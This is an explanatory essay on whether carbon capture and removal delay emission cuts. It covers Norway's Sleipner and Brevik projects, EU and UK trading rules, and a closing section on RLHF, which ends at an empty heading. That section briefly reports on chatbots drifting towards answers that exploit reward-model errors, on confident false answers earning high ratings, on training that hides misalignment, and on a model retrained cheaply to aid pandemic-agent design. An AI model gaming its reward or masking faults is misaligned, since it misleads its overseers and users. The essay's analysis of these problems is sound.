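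*Carbon removal and the empirics of climate delay*, by Markusson, Buck and colleagues, introduces a set of European case studies. Inge-Merete Hougaard found that a range of companies and officials in Denmark had given biochar a surprisingly large place in national climate policy, which allowed intensive livestock farming to continue. Petrochemical companies have presented direct air capture as a future source of carbon for plastics, which spares them from planning for less oil. In another case, more accurate measurement of forests produced more carbon credits to sell without increasing the carbon the forests absorbed.

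The cases suggest how deterrence might happen without anyone planning it, but they are much weaker evidence of how many emission cuts it prevented. Danish farmers had strong reasons to resist cuts before anyone proposed biochar, and plastic makers would have wanted oil anyway. Markusson and colleagues often write of "risks" of deterrence, and argue that deterrence cannot easily be isolated as a single piece of evidence. That may be true of a process spread across industries and ministries, but it also makes the claim hard to disprove. At least one case counts against the claim. In Britain, the lack of agreed standards for measuring the carbon in biochar has so far kept a large market in biochar credits from developing, so few emitters can yet have used such credits in place of cuts.

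### Nine workshops on deterrence

For *Attractions of delay*, McLaren, Willis and colleagues put the question to people closer to climate policy. They held nine workshops in 2018 and 2019, five in London and four online. The 66 participants were 21 academics, 15 people from industry or consultancy, 11 from campaign groups or unions, five from policymaking bodies, four from the media and ten students.

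Each workshop worked through an imagined future in three steps. In 2020 governments and companies promise removal, by 2030 the results disappoint, and by 2050 it is clear how removal held back emission cuts. In one future, power companies use the promise of BECCS to keep their existing power stations running longer. They burn plant matter alongside other fuel without capturing the CO2, and build capture equipment only where they can use the CO2 to produce more oil. The futures also differed politically, from business as usual to authoritarian rule.

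Participants found such futures plausible because they expected industries with a lot to lose to look for loopholes, and governments and industry to each say the other should pay for removal. One participant also blamed "spreadsheet bias", meaning that people trust a plan because the model's numbers add up. Participants thought that cheap methods whose results are hard to check, such as storing carbon in soil, were the most open to exaggerated promises. They thought expensive methods were more likely to end up supplying CO2 for oil recovery or synthetic fuel.

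The sceptics had three main arguments. Some said that the world needs both removal and emission cuts, so both will happen. *Beyond 'doing both'*, a 2026 article on how people talk about removal, finds speakers calling for both without explaining how to achieve them, and objects that this does little to prevent deterrence. Others thought removal too expensive or too limited to replace many cuts. McLaren and colleagues reply that a promise can replace a policy even when the thing promised is small. The remaining sceptics expected someone to step in once the failure became obvious, and one group said that "bullshit has a half-life". Its members put that half-life at less than 15 years, which would still be long enough to build a gas plant. Participants in two groups also pointed out that adapting to climate change had not displaced emission cuts, as people had once feared it would.

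The workshops are poor evidence of how common deterrence is, because the researchers built it into every scenario. Many initial sceptics came to accept the idea during the discussion, but they might have become just as convinced of the opposite if the scenarios had shown removal encouraging emission cuts. McLaren and colleagues also suggest that the sceptics' arguments can be understood as effects of deterrence. On that reading, no participant could have contradicted the theory, because doubting it would count as evidence for it. The workshops are more useful as a source of specific mechanisms that other researchers could look for in company plans and government records.

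Participants also suggested preventive measures. Many distrusted carbon markets, where a company can pay for removal and keep emitting, and wanted governments to treat removal separately from emission cuts. Several proposed requiring fossil fuel producers to remove a growing share of the CO2 that their products release, which would make them pay for removal without relying on a market. McLaren and colleagues warn that even this could encourage misplaced confidence in future removal, or make a slower decline in fossil fuel use seem acceptable.

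## Capture at Sleipner and Brevik in Norway

Since 1991, Norway has taxed the CO2 that oil and gas companies emit from their offshore installations. The tax led to the world's first commercial CO2 store, at the Sleipner gas field in the North Sea. In 2025, a cement works at Brevik, in southern Norway, also began sending CO2 to be stored under the sea. The critics' argument fits these two projects less easily, because a wind farm can replace a coal plant but cannot clean raw natural gas or make cement.

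### A tax on venting

Gas from the Sleipner West field contains about 9% CO2, but the sales contracts allow only 2.5%, according to Lindberg's *CCS on Sleipner*, a history from the Norwegian Petroleum Museum. Equinor (formerly Statoil), the Norwegian oil company that runs the field, had to remove the excess regardless of climate policy. It blends the gas with purer gas from other fields and strips out more CO2 with amines, the method Boundary Dam and Petra Nova use on exhaust.

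Releasing that CO2 would have been the cheapest way to get rid of it if not for the tax, which would have cost the field's owners 1 million kroner a day, according to a project page from MIT. The industry body IOGP Europe puts the amount injected at 2,800 tonnes a day, which makes the tax about 360 kroner a tonne. Since 1996 Equinor has instead pumped the CO2 into the Utsira formation, a layer of porous rock filled with salt water about 800 metres below the seabed. Returning it to the gas reservoir would have raised the CO2 content of the gas still to be produced.

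Without Norway's carbon tax, the CO2 from Sleipner would almost certainly have gone into the air. The field probably did not need storage to stay in business, because its owners had declared it commercial in 1984, seven years before the tax. But Sleipner's existing capture unit may have made it easier to develop Utgard, a nearby field whose output is 16% CO2. Equinor has cleaned Utgard's gas at Sleipner since 2019.

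### The meter and the seismic surveys

Equinor's *Sleipner partnership releases CO2 storage data* (2019) put storage at about 1 million tonnes a year. But Sleipner had not reached a million tonnes in any year since 2001, and it captured 106,000 in 2023, according to figures that Norway's Environment Agency later gave the news site DeSmog (*Norway’s Equinor Forced to Withdraw Key Carbon Capture Claim*, 2025). Equinor removed the claim from its website and said it had failed to update the page.

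A faulty flow meter had also inflated the company's own records between 2017 and March 2021. The table uses the figures in Donnelly's *Norway’s Equinor Admits It ‘Over-reported’ Amount of Carbon Captured at Flagship Project* (2024).

| Year | Tonnes first reported | Tonnes after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 679,000 | 557,000 |
| 2018 | 603,000 | 509,000 |
| 2019 | 649,000 | 482,000 |
| 2020 | 660,000 | 506,000 |

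The correction lowered the total for the whole period from 2.70 million to 2.12 million tonnes. Donnelly gives the error as 28%, measured against the corrected figure, but it is 22% of the original figure. The agency compiles what companies report, so its figures could not have exposed the fault independently.

Equinor attributes the shrinking tonnage to falling gas production, which leaves less CO2 to strip out, so the decline is not itself a failure. The company says it injected 99.7% of the CO2 it captured at Sleipner over five years. IOGP Europe counts more than 19 million tonnes stored there by the end of 2020. If that total still includes the metering error, correcting it would remove only about half a million tonnes.

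Most of the evidence that the CO2 has stayed underground comes from seismic surveys, in which ships send sound waves into the rock and map the echoes. Lindberg reports that the CO2 is spreading through a growing area of the formation with no sign of a leak. Donnelly cites a 2023 report by Grant Hauber of IEEFA, which found that CO2 at Sleipner had moved in unpredicted ways and that Equinor had to drill a new injection well at Snøhvit, its other storage project. These findings are compatible, since the rock has held the CO2 even though the operator could not fully predict where it would go. That uncertainty matters to anyone approving a new site based on a forecast.

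### The gas that customers burn

Sleipner stores only CO2 that was already in the raw gas. Suppose that 100 molecules of raw gas consist of 9 of CO2 and 91 of methane. To lower the CO2 to 2.5%, the operator has to remove about 6.7 of the 9 molecules. Customers then burn the methane, which produces 91 molecules of CO2, and release the remaining 2.3 as well. About 7% of the carbon goes underground and the other 93% reaches the air. The real share stored is probably lower, because blending also reduces the CO2 concentration and some of the fuel contains more carbon per molecule than methane does.

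Sleipner's own turbines, which also power neighbouring fields, emitted 658,000 tonnes in 2023, six times what the project stored. Equinor, the company with the longest experience of storing CO2, has preferred clean power to more capture where clean power was a workable alternative. It plans to cut the turbines' emissions by about 160,000 tonnes a year by supplying electricity to the area. It also chose electrification at Snøhvit's gas export plant, where Donnelly reports that more capture would have cost at least $3.4 billion and electrification about $1.2 billion.

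Equinor's operations and products accounted for 262 million tonnes of CO2 in 2023, and the company stored 0.8 million tonnes. It wants to be able to store 30 to 50 million tonnes a year by 2035, which would be at most about a fifth of its 2023 emissions. It has also announced plans to spend up to $6.7 billion a year on new Norwegian oil and gas drilling until 2035. Ketan Joshi, a climate consultant in Oslo, told DeSmog that Equinor uses its storage targets "as a way of simulating action without actually performing it". Equinor does store very little compared with what it emits, but these figures don't show that it would drill less if it had no storage projects to advertise.

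### Why clean power cannot clean up cement

Cement makers heat limestone in a kiln until it splits into lime and CO2, the same reaction that Stratos uses to release the CO2 it has caught. Every 100 kilograms of pure limestone gives 56 kilograms of lime and 44 kilograms of CO2. A cleaner source of heat would remove the emissions from the fuel but not those from the limestone. The Global CCS Institute, which promotes carbon capture, attributes about two thirds of the industry's emissions to the limestone, and up to 8% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions to cement (*Brevik CCS Facility Profile*, 2026).

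The Brevik cement works belongs to the German company Heidelberg Materials and emits about 800,000 tonnes of CO2 a year. Engineers designed its capture plant for 400,000 tonnes because the available waste heat could support roughly that much. Using waste heat avoids the need for a separate gas plant like Petra Nova's, but half the CO2 still escapes. If Brevik resembles the industry average, its limestone alone releases about 530,000 tonnes a year, so even at full capacity the plant would capture less CO2 than the limestone releases.

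Ships carry the liquefied CO2 to a terminal at Øygarden on the west coast. A 100-kilometre pipeline takes it from there to a store about 2,600 metres under the seabed. Northern Lights, a joint venture of Equinor, Shell and TotalEnergies, runs the ships and the store. The store can take 1.5 million tonnes a year, and Global Cement reports that a second phase will raise this to more than 5 million from 2028.

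The capture plant cost about €421 million. The Norwegian state paid about 80% of that and pays the same share of the running costs, according to Carbon Commentary's *The hidden failure of the world's most important carbon capture site*. The state agency Gassnova, which coordinated the project, explains why in *Knowledge Sharing 2026*. When planning began in 2015, an EU emission permit cost about €6 a tonne and there was no business model for capturing industrial CO2. Norway wanted to prove that the whole chain worked so that later projects would cost less.

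At Sleipner, a tax was enough to justify storing the CO2 because Equinor had to separate it anyway. A cement works has to pay for the separation too. The Global CCS Institute estimates the full cost at about €100 a tonne, while Carbon Commentary guesses €150. An EU permit cost €68 in March 2026, according to S&P Global's *Danish CCS fund exits ‘good’ sign of risk shifting to industry*.

### Brevik since its opening

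Brevik captured 58,000 tonnes of CO2 in 2025, Andersen (2026) reported in the Norwegian engineering press. Heidelberg says it shipped around 50,000 tonnes by the end of the year, and Northern Lights' *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 40,000 tonnes stored. The differences are probably CO2 still in tanks or on ships.

Heidelberg had promised 360,000 tonnes in the first year. Carbon Commentary, using the Norwegian regulator's injection data, counted about 105,000 tonnes stored from August 2025 to the end of May 2026. That is less than a third of the roughly 333,000 tonnes that ten months at full capacity would have yielded, and about 16% of what the cement works would normally emit in that time.

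Jan Theulen of Heidelberg nevertheless said in March 2026 that the plant had reached 90% performance after eight months. Both figures could be right if the plant performs well on its good days but has few of them, as happened at Boundary Dam. The kiln was shut for its winter overhaul when he spoke. Heidelberg told reporters that a slow start was normal for such a project and that the plant had recently reached the promised level, though the company had previously said that the start-up phase ended in summer 2025.

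Some of the causes are mundane. A scrubber ahead of the compressor vibrated in the first month. Tor Gautestad, who manages the capture plant, told Gassnova's conference that valves exposed to pressurised CO2 had caused many friction problems and all needed modification. He also said that tuning the control system takes months or even years. Many of the engineers came from the oil industry and built to its standards, so one air vessel and its fittings cost ten times as much as the works' existing equivalent. A later project could avoid some of these problems. Boundary Dam also started badly and improved, so Brevik's first year is a poor guide to its later performance.

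### The break-even test for a cement works

The break-even test assumed that whatever replaces an old plant emits nothing. No such replacement exists yet for a cement works on any large scale, and if Brevik closed, builders would buy cement from another kiln. Let e be the replacement's emissions as a share of the old plant's, for the same output. Keeping the old plant open with capture for D extra years then raises total emissions only if

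D × (1 − c − e) > R × c

If e is at least 1 − c, the left side is never positive, so extending the plant's life does not raise total emissions. At Brevik's design capture rate (c = 0.5), a longer life could raise the total only if a rival made cement with less than half the emissions Brevik would have without capture. At the 16% rate achieved so far, that threshold rises to 84%.

Ordinary methods can reach that second threshold. Cement makers can replace part of the clinker, the kiln's product, with ground slag or heated clay. A blend that cut emissions by a third would cut them by more than Brevik's capture plant has in practice, though by less than the plant was designed to. Carbon Commentary notes that other cement companies have concentrated on different ways to cut emissions. Owners can also combine blending with capture, since using less clinker leaves less CO2 to capture. The lack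 of a perfect substitute is therefore a strong argument for capture, but it becomes much weaker if the capture mostly doesn't work.

### A way out through bioenergy

Vergragt and colleagues also asked in 2011 whether capture could develop without deepening dependence on fossil fuels. They drew up criteria for estimating how locked in a technology is and applied them to the fossil energy system with capture added. They then compared capture on fossil fuels with BECCS, treating each as a niche, a small protected space where a new technology can develop. Capture can in principle work on any large source of CO2, but companies and governments had mostly tied it to coal plants, which Vergragt and colleagues thought risked crowding out BECCS as well as causing lock-in. They concluded that large-scale BECCS was feasible under certain conditions and would largely avoid the lock-in.

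BECCS can be left out of a CO2 network even if somebody else builds the pipes. Jagu and Massol modelled how fossil and bioenergy plants share CO2 infrastructure under rules that credit only net removal. Such rules stop a bioenergy plant from earning money for removal it hasn't achieved, but they can also keep it from joining the network. In an invented case, the carbon price and the removal credit are both €150 a tonne, capture costs €70, and transport and storage cost €50. A fossil plant saves €150 on each tonne it stores and spends €120. A bioenergy plant that emits 0.4 tonnes in growing and processing fuel for each tonne it stores earns only €90, so it stays out, and the partners plan the pipeline without it.

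Hafslund Celsio, which burns Oslo's waste, is building a plant to capture 350,000 tonnes of CO2 a year from 2029 and send it to Northern Lights, a shared store built by oil companies. About half of that CO2 comes from plant matter and so counts as removal. The project lost an EU funding competition to larger emitters and stopped while its costs rose, then restarted after Microsoft and Frontier, a group that buys removal credits, ordered 1.2 million tonnes between them. Northern Lights now has seven industrial customers in four countries, and the newest, a waste plant in Sweden, also plans to capture both fossil and plant-based CO2, according to OE Digital's *Northern Lights Signs Up Second Swedish CCS Customer*. The store has therefore not excluded bioenergy, though Oslo's plant needed buyers from outside the energy system to join.

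### Who decides what is hard to abate

Companies often describe cement, steel and chemicals as "hard to abate". A TotalEnergies executive used the phrase when the Northern Lights CO2 store started work, and his company earns more from the store if more industries qualify. The phrase can mean that a process gives off CO2 whatever energy it uses, or that cutting its emissions is expensive. Cement fits the first meaning because limestone gives off CO2 when heated. In other industries, "hard" means expensive, and the expense depends on prices, subsidies and how thoroughly the owner has looked for alternatives.

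Such claims also go out of date. Scott, Gilfillan and colleagues wrote in *Last chance for carbon capture and storage* (2013) that no alternative yet existed for cutting emissions from the "continued use of fossil fuels for electricity generation", or from steel, cement and fertiliser production. The claim about electricity holds only if one assumes that fossil plants will keep running. Nils Markusson, a co-author, later described promises of carbon removal as defensive fixes.

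Fertiliser is a harder case to judge. In September 2026 the Norwegian company Yara opened a capture plant at Sluiskil in the Netherlands that can send up to 800,000 tonnes of CO2 a year to Northern Lights. It cost €194 million, according to PortNews' *Yara opens Europe’s largest carbon capture plant in Netherlands*, or about €240 per tonne of yearly capacity, compared with roughly €1,050 at Brevik. Ammonia factories already separate CO2 from the hydrogen they make from natural gas, much as Sleipner separates it from the gas itself. But producers can make hydrogen from water with clean electricity, at a higher price. Capture is cheapest in industries like this one, which have another way to make their product, and much more expensive in cement, which needs it most.

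The IPCC considers carbon capture critical for cement and chemicals, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) also expects it to play a large role. In an older IEA roadmap, which Equinor quotes in its own material, the world stores more than 7 billion tonnes a year by 2050, about 140 times today's capacity. But in a 2023 report on oil and gas companies, the agency's director, Fatih Birol, told the industry to let go of "the illusion that implausibly large amounts of carbon capture are the solution". Both bodies support capture in cement, but that does not mean they endorse it wherever an incumbent says change is hard.

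Denmark has tied its support to results more tightly than Norway did. According to CemNet's *Denmark awards EUR2.2bn carbon capture deal to Aalborg Portland*, it agreed in 2026 to pay the cement maker €117 for each tonne of CO2 it stores over 15 years, with a target of 1.25 million tonnes a year by 2030. A first year like Brevik's would cost the company most of its subsidy. But the payment has the same flaw as the American tax credit, because a works that cut its clinker far enough would be paid for fewer tonnes.

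## EU and UK rules on how much carbon removal may count

*Beyond 'doing both'* criticises vague calls for both carbon removal and emission cuts. In the article, Nils Markusson and two colleagues sort statements from companies, governments and researchers into four grades, from the vaguest to the most precise.

| Wording | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Removal buys time | Rarely stated openly now, though many climate scenarios rely on it | Whether cuts have to speed up at all |
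| "Just do both" | Carbonfuture, a marketplace for removal credits, compares cuts to turning off a tap and removal to unplugging the drain | Which matters more |
| Both removal and rapid, deep cuts | Airfix, a BECCS developer, wants drastic cuts but stresses that they will not be enough | How small removal's share should be |
| Cuts first | Axa, an insurer, wants emissions reduced "first and foremost" | How much, by when and in which industries |

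Markusson and his colleagues want speakers to go further than the last grade by saying how little removal can contribute compared with cuts, and how much each main source of emissions has to fall. Their best example is a 2023 statement by the Club of Rome, a group that campaigns on global problems, which called for an end to unabated coal by 2050 and a 60–90% reduction in oil and unabated gas. They also want a limit on residual emissions, which would be reserved for essential activities and not allowed for those that are merely expensive or politically awkward to cut.

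The paper is an opinion piece and does not test whether better wording changes anyone's decisions. It concedes that better wording would not be enough by itself. A company can promise "cuts first" while it builds a gas plant. The paper therefore also calls for governments to set separate targets for cuts and for removal.

### What separate targets would do

A net target combines emission cuts and carbon removal, so a country can reach net zero by emitting and removing 50 million tonnes or 300 million. With separate targets, extra removal cannot make up for missing cuts. Ampah, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling carbon removal without delaying emission reductions*, recommend that governments mandate both cuts and removal at the same time, with removal starting soon. The World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, wants separate targets in countries' long-term climate strategies.

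Under a net target, farmers could store carbon in their soil and keep producing as much beef as before. Separate targets would require them to cut emissions as well, so the stored carbon would add to those cuts. Grant and colleagues found that almost all modelled scenarios neglect this use of carbon removal.

At the UN Environment Assembly in Nairobi in March 2019, the American and Saudi delegations objected to describing geoengineering, which in that debate included carbon removal, as no substitute for faster emission cuts. Few governments have separated removal from emission cuts in law. According to *Policymaking and governance* (Lebling, Brutschin and colleagues, 2026), no G20 country had a legally binding target specifically for removal at the end of 2025. The closest equivalent is an EU target for forests and soils.

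### The EU's limit for 2030

The EU must cut its net emissions by at least 55% from 1990 levels by 2030. Its climate law lets net removals contribute at most 225 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent to that target. Net removals are what forests, soils and other land take up, minus what they release. Assuming 1990 emissions of roughly 4.7 billion tonnes net and 4.9 billion gross (before subtracting removals), a 55% cut leaves about 2.12 billion tonnes of net emissions. Each tonne of removal that counts allows one more tonne of gross emissions.

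| Net removals counted | Highest gross emissions in 2030 | Cut from 1990 gross emissions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.12 billion tonnes | 56.8% |
| 225 million tonnes, the limit | 2.34 billion tonnes | 52.2% |
| 310 million tonnes | 2.43 billion tonnes | 50.5% |

The last row uses the EU's binding target for land, 310 million tonnes of net removal a year by 2030. If the land sector met that target and all of it counted, the EU could emit 85 million tonnes more than the limit allows. The limit therefore raises the required cut by about 1.7 percentage points. The increase is modest, but the limit works as a separate target for cuts, because gross emissions cannot exceed about 2.34 billion tonnes however much carbon forests absorb.

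The European Environment Agency thinks the EU is highly unlikely to reach 310 million tonnes of removal, and Lebling and colleagues cite research showing that the forest sink is shrinking. Their figures for 2014–2023 imply average removal of about 265 million tonnes. At that level, the limit would require only 40 million tonnes of extra cuts. If removal fell below 225 million tonnes, the limit would require no extra cuts, but the EU would have to cut emissions further to make up for the missing removal.

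### Credits from abroad in 2040

The EU has adopted a target of cutting net emissions to 90% below their 1990 level by 2040. From 2036 it may meet part of that target with international credits, which pay for climate projects in other countries, up to 5% of its 1990 net emissions. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives the resulting minimum domestic reduction as 85%. Net emissions inside the EU could then be 15% of the 1990 level instead of 10%, a difference of about 235 million tonnes a year on the baseline above.

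Most international credits traded today come from projects that reduce or avoid emissions, according to Carbon Gap's *Reaction Paper* (2026). Carbon Gap, a charity that works on European removal policy, complains that EU rules would require strict monitoring of carbon removal within the EU while the criteria for foreign credits are still undecided.

### A small carbon market

The EU and the UK also plan to include carbon removal in their emissions trading schemes. The government issues a limited number of allowances, and companies must hand in one for every tonne they emit. The limit, called the cap, falls over time. Companies that can cut emissions cheaply do so, leaving the allowances to others. The EU's scheme covers about 40% of its emissions, mainly from power, industry, aviation and shipping.

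A hypothetical market shows why the treatment of the cap matters. Suppose companies would emit 100 million tonnes a year if emitting were free, and each further million tonnes they cut costs £2 a tonne more than the one before. The government issues 60 million allowances. Companies have to cut 40 million tonnes, and the price of an allowance settles at £80, the cost of the last tonne cut. Removal companies offer 10 million tonnes at £60 a tonne.

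| Treatment of the cap | Removal delivered (million tonnes) | Gross emissions (million tonnes) | Allowance price | Net emissions (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal in the market | 0 | 60 | £80 | 60 |
| Removal allowances added on top | 10 | 70 | £60 | 60 |
| Removal allowances replace emission allowances | 10 | 60 | £80 | 50 |
| Cap raised by 10 in advance to pay for removal | 10 | 70 | £60 | 60 |
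| Cap raised by 10 in advance to pay for removal | 2 | 70 | £60 | 68 |

If the government adds removal allowances on top of the cap, companies cut 30 million tonnes instead of 40. Removal then replaces cuts, and net emissions are no lower than without removal. If the government instead replaces emission allowances with removal allowances, companies still cut 40 million tonnes and the removal lowers net emissions further. Raising the cap in advance does the most harm if removal falls short, because companies have already used the additional allowances.

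### Britain keeps its cap

In the UK, removal allowances will replace emission allowances. Under the UK Government's *Integrating Greenhouse Gas Removals in the UK Emissions Trading Scheme* (2025), a joint decision with the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish authorities, the total number of allowances stays on the path already planned, and the government will auction one fewer emission allowance for each removal allowance that enters. Of 121 respondents to the consultation question on this, 103 agreed. The Climate Change Committee, the government's statutory adviser, had warned in 2022 that removals should not substitute for cuts in other sectors.

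Operators will receive allowances only after their removals are verified, so a failed project leaves emission allowances in place and adds none to the total. Removals must take place in the UK, and operators must show that they can store the carbon for at least 200 years and make up for any that escapes. The government has not decided whether to include woodland. It aims to pass the legislation by the end of 2028 and start including removals by the end of 2029.

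In the invented market, this choice would cost the government £800 million a year, because removal companies would receive 10 million allowances that the government could have sold for £80 each. Taxpayers would therefore bear much of the cost of removal.

The UK Government says its approach will "eliminate mitigation deterrence". That is plausible for removal that enters under the present cap. But for the longer term the government is also considering what it calls a net cap, which would issue fewer emission allowances and let any number of removal allowances enter above them. In the example, it might issue 50 million. If 20 million tonnes of removal arrived, companies could emit 70 million tonnes. If only 2 million arrived, they could emit 52 million and the price would rise to £96. Net emissions would be 50 million tonnes in both cases, but a company that expected a net cap could put off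 cuts now and plan to buy removal later.

The government says it will make that change only when removal is a dependable source of allowances and the remaining emissions are largely hard to abate "due to technical or economic constraints". The word "economic" admits emissions that are merely expensive to cut, which Markusson and his colleagues want to exclude. The government's general statement of purpose also falls in their third grade, since it calls for more removal "at the same time as continuing with steep emissions reductions". Its rule for the cap is much more exact than this wording.

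In *Open consultation on Integrating Greenhouse Gas Removals in the UK Emissions Trading* (2024), the campaign group Carbon Market Watch strongly opposed admitting carbon removal to the scheme, but preferred a falling gross cap to the alternatives.

### The EU plans to raise its cap

On 17 July 2026 the European Commission proposed the opposite for 2031 to 2040. The proposal would add 250 million allowances to the cap, auction them, and spend the money on 250 million tonnes of removal from BECCS and direct air capture (van Thuyne, 2026, *The Revision Of The EU Emissions Trading System*). A central buyer would purchase the removal, so most companies would go on trading ordinary allowances. Operators could also count permanent removal from their own BECCS plants against their fossil emissions (Mondaq, *EU-kommissionen föreslår en ny inriktning för EU:s utsläppshandel efter 2030*).

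If the plan works, net emissions stay where they would have been and industry can emit 250 million tonnes more. The European Commission acknowledges that a "pre-increase of the cap" makes the net result uncertain. It accepts this risk to build up removal and keep industry from moving abroad, and says that a sufficient budget and a later review will limit the risk.

The budget for removal looks small. The Commission would reserve another 10 million allowances in case removal costs more than the first auctions raise. That makes 260 million allowances to pay for 250 million tonnes, which is enough only if removal costs on average no more than 4% above the price of an allowance. If allowances sold for €100 and removal cost €200 a tonne, the €26 billion raised would buy 130 million tonnes, leaving 120 million tonnes of extra emissions without matching removal.

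Carbon Gap, which supports bringing removal into the market, raises two further problems. The proposal commits the EU to auctioning the allowances but not to obtaining 250 million tonnes of removal. It also seems to return allowances set aside for removal to the general pool if nobody auctions them for that purpose, which could release up to 250 million allowances without any matching removal. The Commission has a safeguard for international credits. If good ones are not available by early 2033, the cap will fall by 2.7% a year from 2036 instead of 1.7%. Carbon Gap wants a similar safeguard for removal.

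Ottmar Edenhofer, now director of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, welcomed the plan as Europe's first credible long-term framework for investing in removal. Sven Harmeling of Climate Action Network Europe said it would weaken the carbon price and create loopholes, according to Dwyer (2026), in *Q&A*. WWF estimates that the whole proposal would allow 2 billion extra tonnes of emissions, and a Green member of the European Parliament puts it at 1.4 billion. The 250 million allowances linked to removal would account for less than a fifth of either figure, even if no removal arrived. Most of the rest would come from changes such as a slower fall in the cap, which could be justified without any promise of removal.

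Governments and the European Parliament still have to agree on the proposal. Ireland, which chairs the governments' negotiations in the second half of 2026, wanted them to reach a common position by mid-December. The EU and UK are also negotiating a link between their markets. If British companies could use EU allowances, Britain's stricter rule would no longer guarantee that carbon removal added to emissions cuts instead of replacing them.

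### Cost and demand

Economists object, with good reason, that strict separation can make the same net result more expensive. Suppose the invented market aims for net emissions of 50 million tonnes and can buy any amount of removal at £60 a tonne. The cheapest plan is to cut 30 million tonnes and remove 20 million, for £2.1 billion. A rule requiring 40 million tonnes of cuts raises the cost to £2.2 billion, about 5% more. The gap would widen if removal became cheaper. The UK Government gives this kind of efficiency as its reason for considering a net cap.

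The calculation treats a removed tonne as equal to an avoided one and assumes the removal company delivers it. If the planned removal fails, the cheaper plan leaves 70 million tonnes of emissions and the stricter one leaves 60 million. Supporters of separation also argue that cheap removal now can keep emitters using equipment that costs more to replace later. Most removal currently costs more than an allowance, so separation costs emitters little.

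That price gap leads to the other main objection, that a strict rule will leave removal without buyers. Lebling and colleagues find that governments have mostly subsidised supply and done much less to create demand, so the market depends on voluntary buyers such as Microsoft. Britain's decision gives removal companies allowances to sell, but the allowance price is too low for most of them to manage without a subsidy. In the consultation, 20 respondents proposed making companies meet a minimum share of their obligations with removal.

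Grey (2026), in *What the EU ETS proposal means for carbon removal*, calls the Commission's plan the industry's biggest demand signal yet. Grey works for Isometric, a company that certifies removal credits. 250 million tonnes over ten years would be 25 million a year, nearly 50 times what BECCS and direct air capture together removed worldwide in 2025. But Brazzola, Tenkhoff and Sultani (2026), in *Die Integration der CO2-Entnahme in den Emissionshandel der EU*, think the proposal gives too weak an incentive to scale up the technology.

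A limit on how much removal counts reduces demand for removal if it stands alone. Separate targets in the full sense also require a set amount of removal, which creates demand without giving emitters more room to emit. Carbon Market Watch's *A co-created proposal for an EU permanent carbon dioxide removal* (2025) outlines one design, an EU compliance scheme for removals with a central platform to buy and resell credits. Somebody would have to pay for the scheme, and the Commission is currently trying to make carbon rules cheaper for industry.

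## Training chatbots on human feedback

Few companies would store CO2 or buy carbon removal without a tax, a subsidy or a rule, because their customers get nothing directly from it. AI companies, however, have a commercial reason to make chatbots behave well, since people prefer polite ones. Some critics think this turns safety work into a way of spreading AI. They argue that fixing a system's obvious faults makes it acceptable to customers and governments, so more people come to rely on it and the dangers that remain grow with its use. The method they discuss most is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly.

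### From ratings to a chatbot

A language model such as OpenAI's GPT-3 learns to predict the next piece of text from a huge collection of writing. It can continue a passage in almost any style, including an abusive one, but it often fails to do what a user asks. Developers use RLHF to turn such a model into an assistant:

1. People write examples of good answers, and developers train the model to imitate them.
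2. The model produces several answers to the same request, and people rank them.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings by giving each answer a score.
4. The chatbot answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The reward model usually turns scores into predictions with the formula

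P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(a − b)))

where a and b are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores predict an even split. A lead of one point predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time, and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the rankings that people gave. In the last step, developers usually also penalise the chatbot for moving far from its earlier behaviour. Without that penalty, it can drift towards odd answers that score well only because of mistakes in the reward model.

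Raters can reward only what looks good to them, so a confident false answer may score well if nobody notices the error.

RLHF grew out of AI safety work. Paul Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, recalls writing about the idea in 2015 and working on it at OpenAI from 2017. He expected simple versions to have problems, because people find it hard to judge the consequences of an AI system's actions. But most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so he wanted to show that it worked and then build harder methods on it. A team at OpenAI finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019, and colleagues later put the method into products.

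OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Human feedback had therefore done more to please users than a roughly 135-fold increase in size, which gave any company selling a language model a reason to use the method.

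### Safety that the market supplies

Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, makes the clearest version of the critics' argument. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he called practical alignment work, which tries to get AI systems to do what people intend, "extremely accelerationist". He thought that if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users could easily push into saying terrible things, AI would still be getting minor mentions on the inside pages of newspapers. He compared alignment methods to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb explodes, which made the weapons usable because nobody would build bombs that went off at random.

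In a later essay, *ASI existential risk* (2025), Nielsen called alignment work "market-supplied safety". Companies pay for it because it helps them sell their products, and it reduces some risks. He thinks the market supplies too little of other kinds of safety, such as preventing people from using AI to make dangerous technologies. Training one company's chatbot to refuse to help with this does not stop a military or a criminal group from building a version that complies. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to retrain a freely available model to be far more helpful in generating pandemic agents.

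*RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem* adds that the method hides misalignment. A model that has learned to give pleasing answers may still have faults that would have been obvious without the training.

None of these writers appears to have compared RLHF with carbon capture, so that parallel is an extension of their argument. The nearest comparison is in the Astral Codex Ten post *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, where the blogger Scott Alexander imagines Greenpeace and Exxon attending the same parties as members of one "fossil fuel community" to illustrate how closely AI safety researchers work with the companies whose products worry them. *Is AI safety the new climate change?* treats both AI safety and climate change as problems of political will more than of missing technology.

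The parallel is imperfect because ChatGPT was a new product in 2022, with no old plant or expiring licence for a fix to extend. If the critics are right, RLHF helped establish a new system, and any lock-in came afterwards. Of the three ways a fix can prolong what it repairs, weakening regulation fits best, since Nielsen says alignment work makes AI systems "far more palatable to governments".

### How much did RLHF speed things up?

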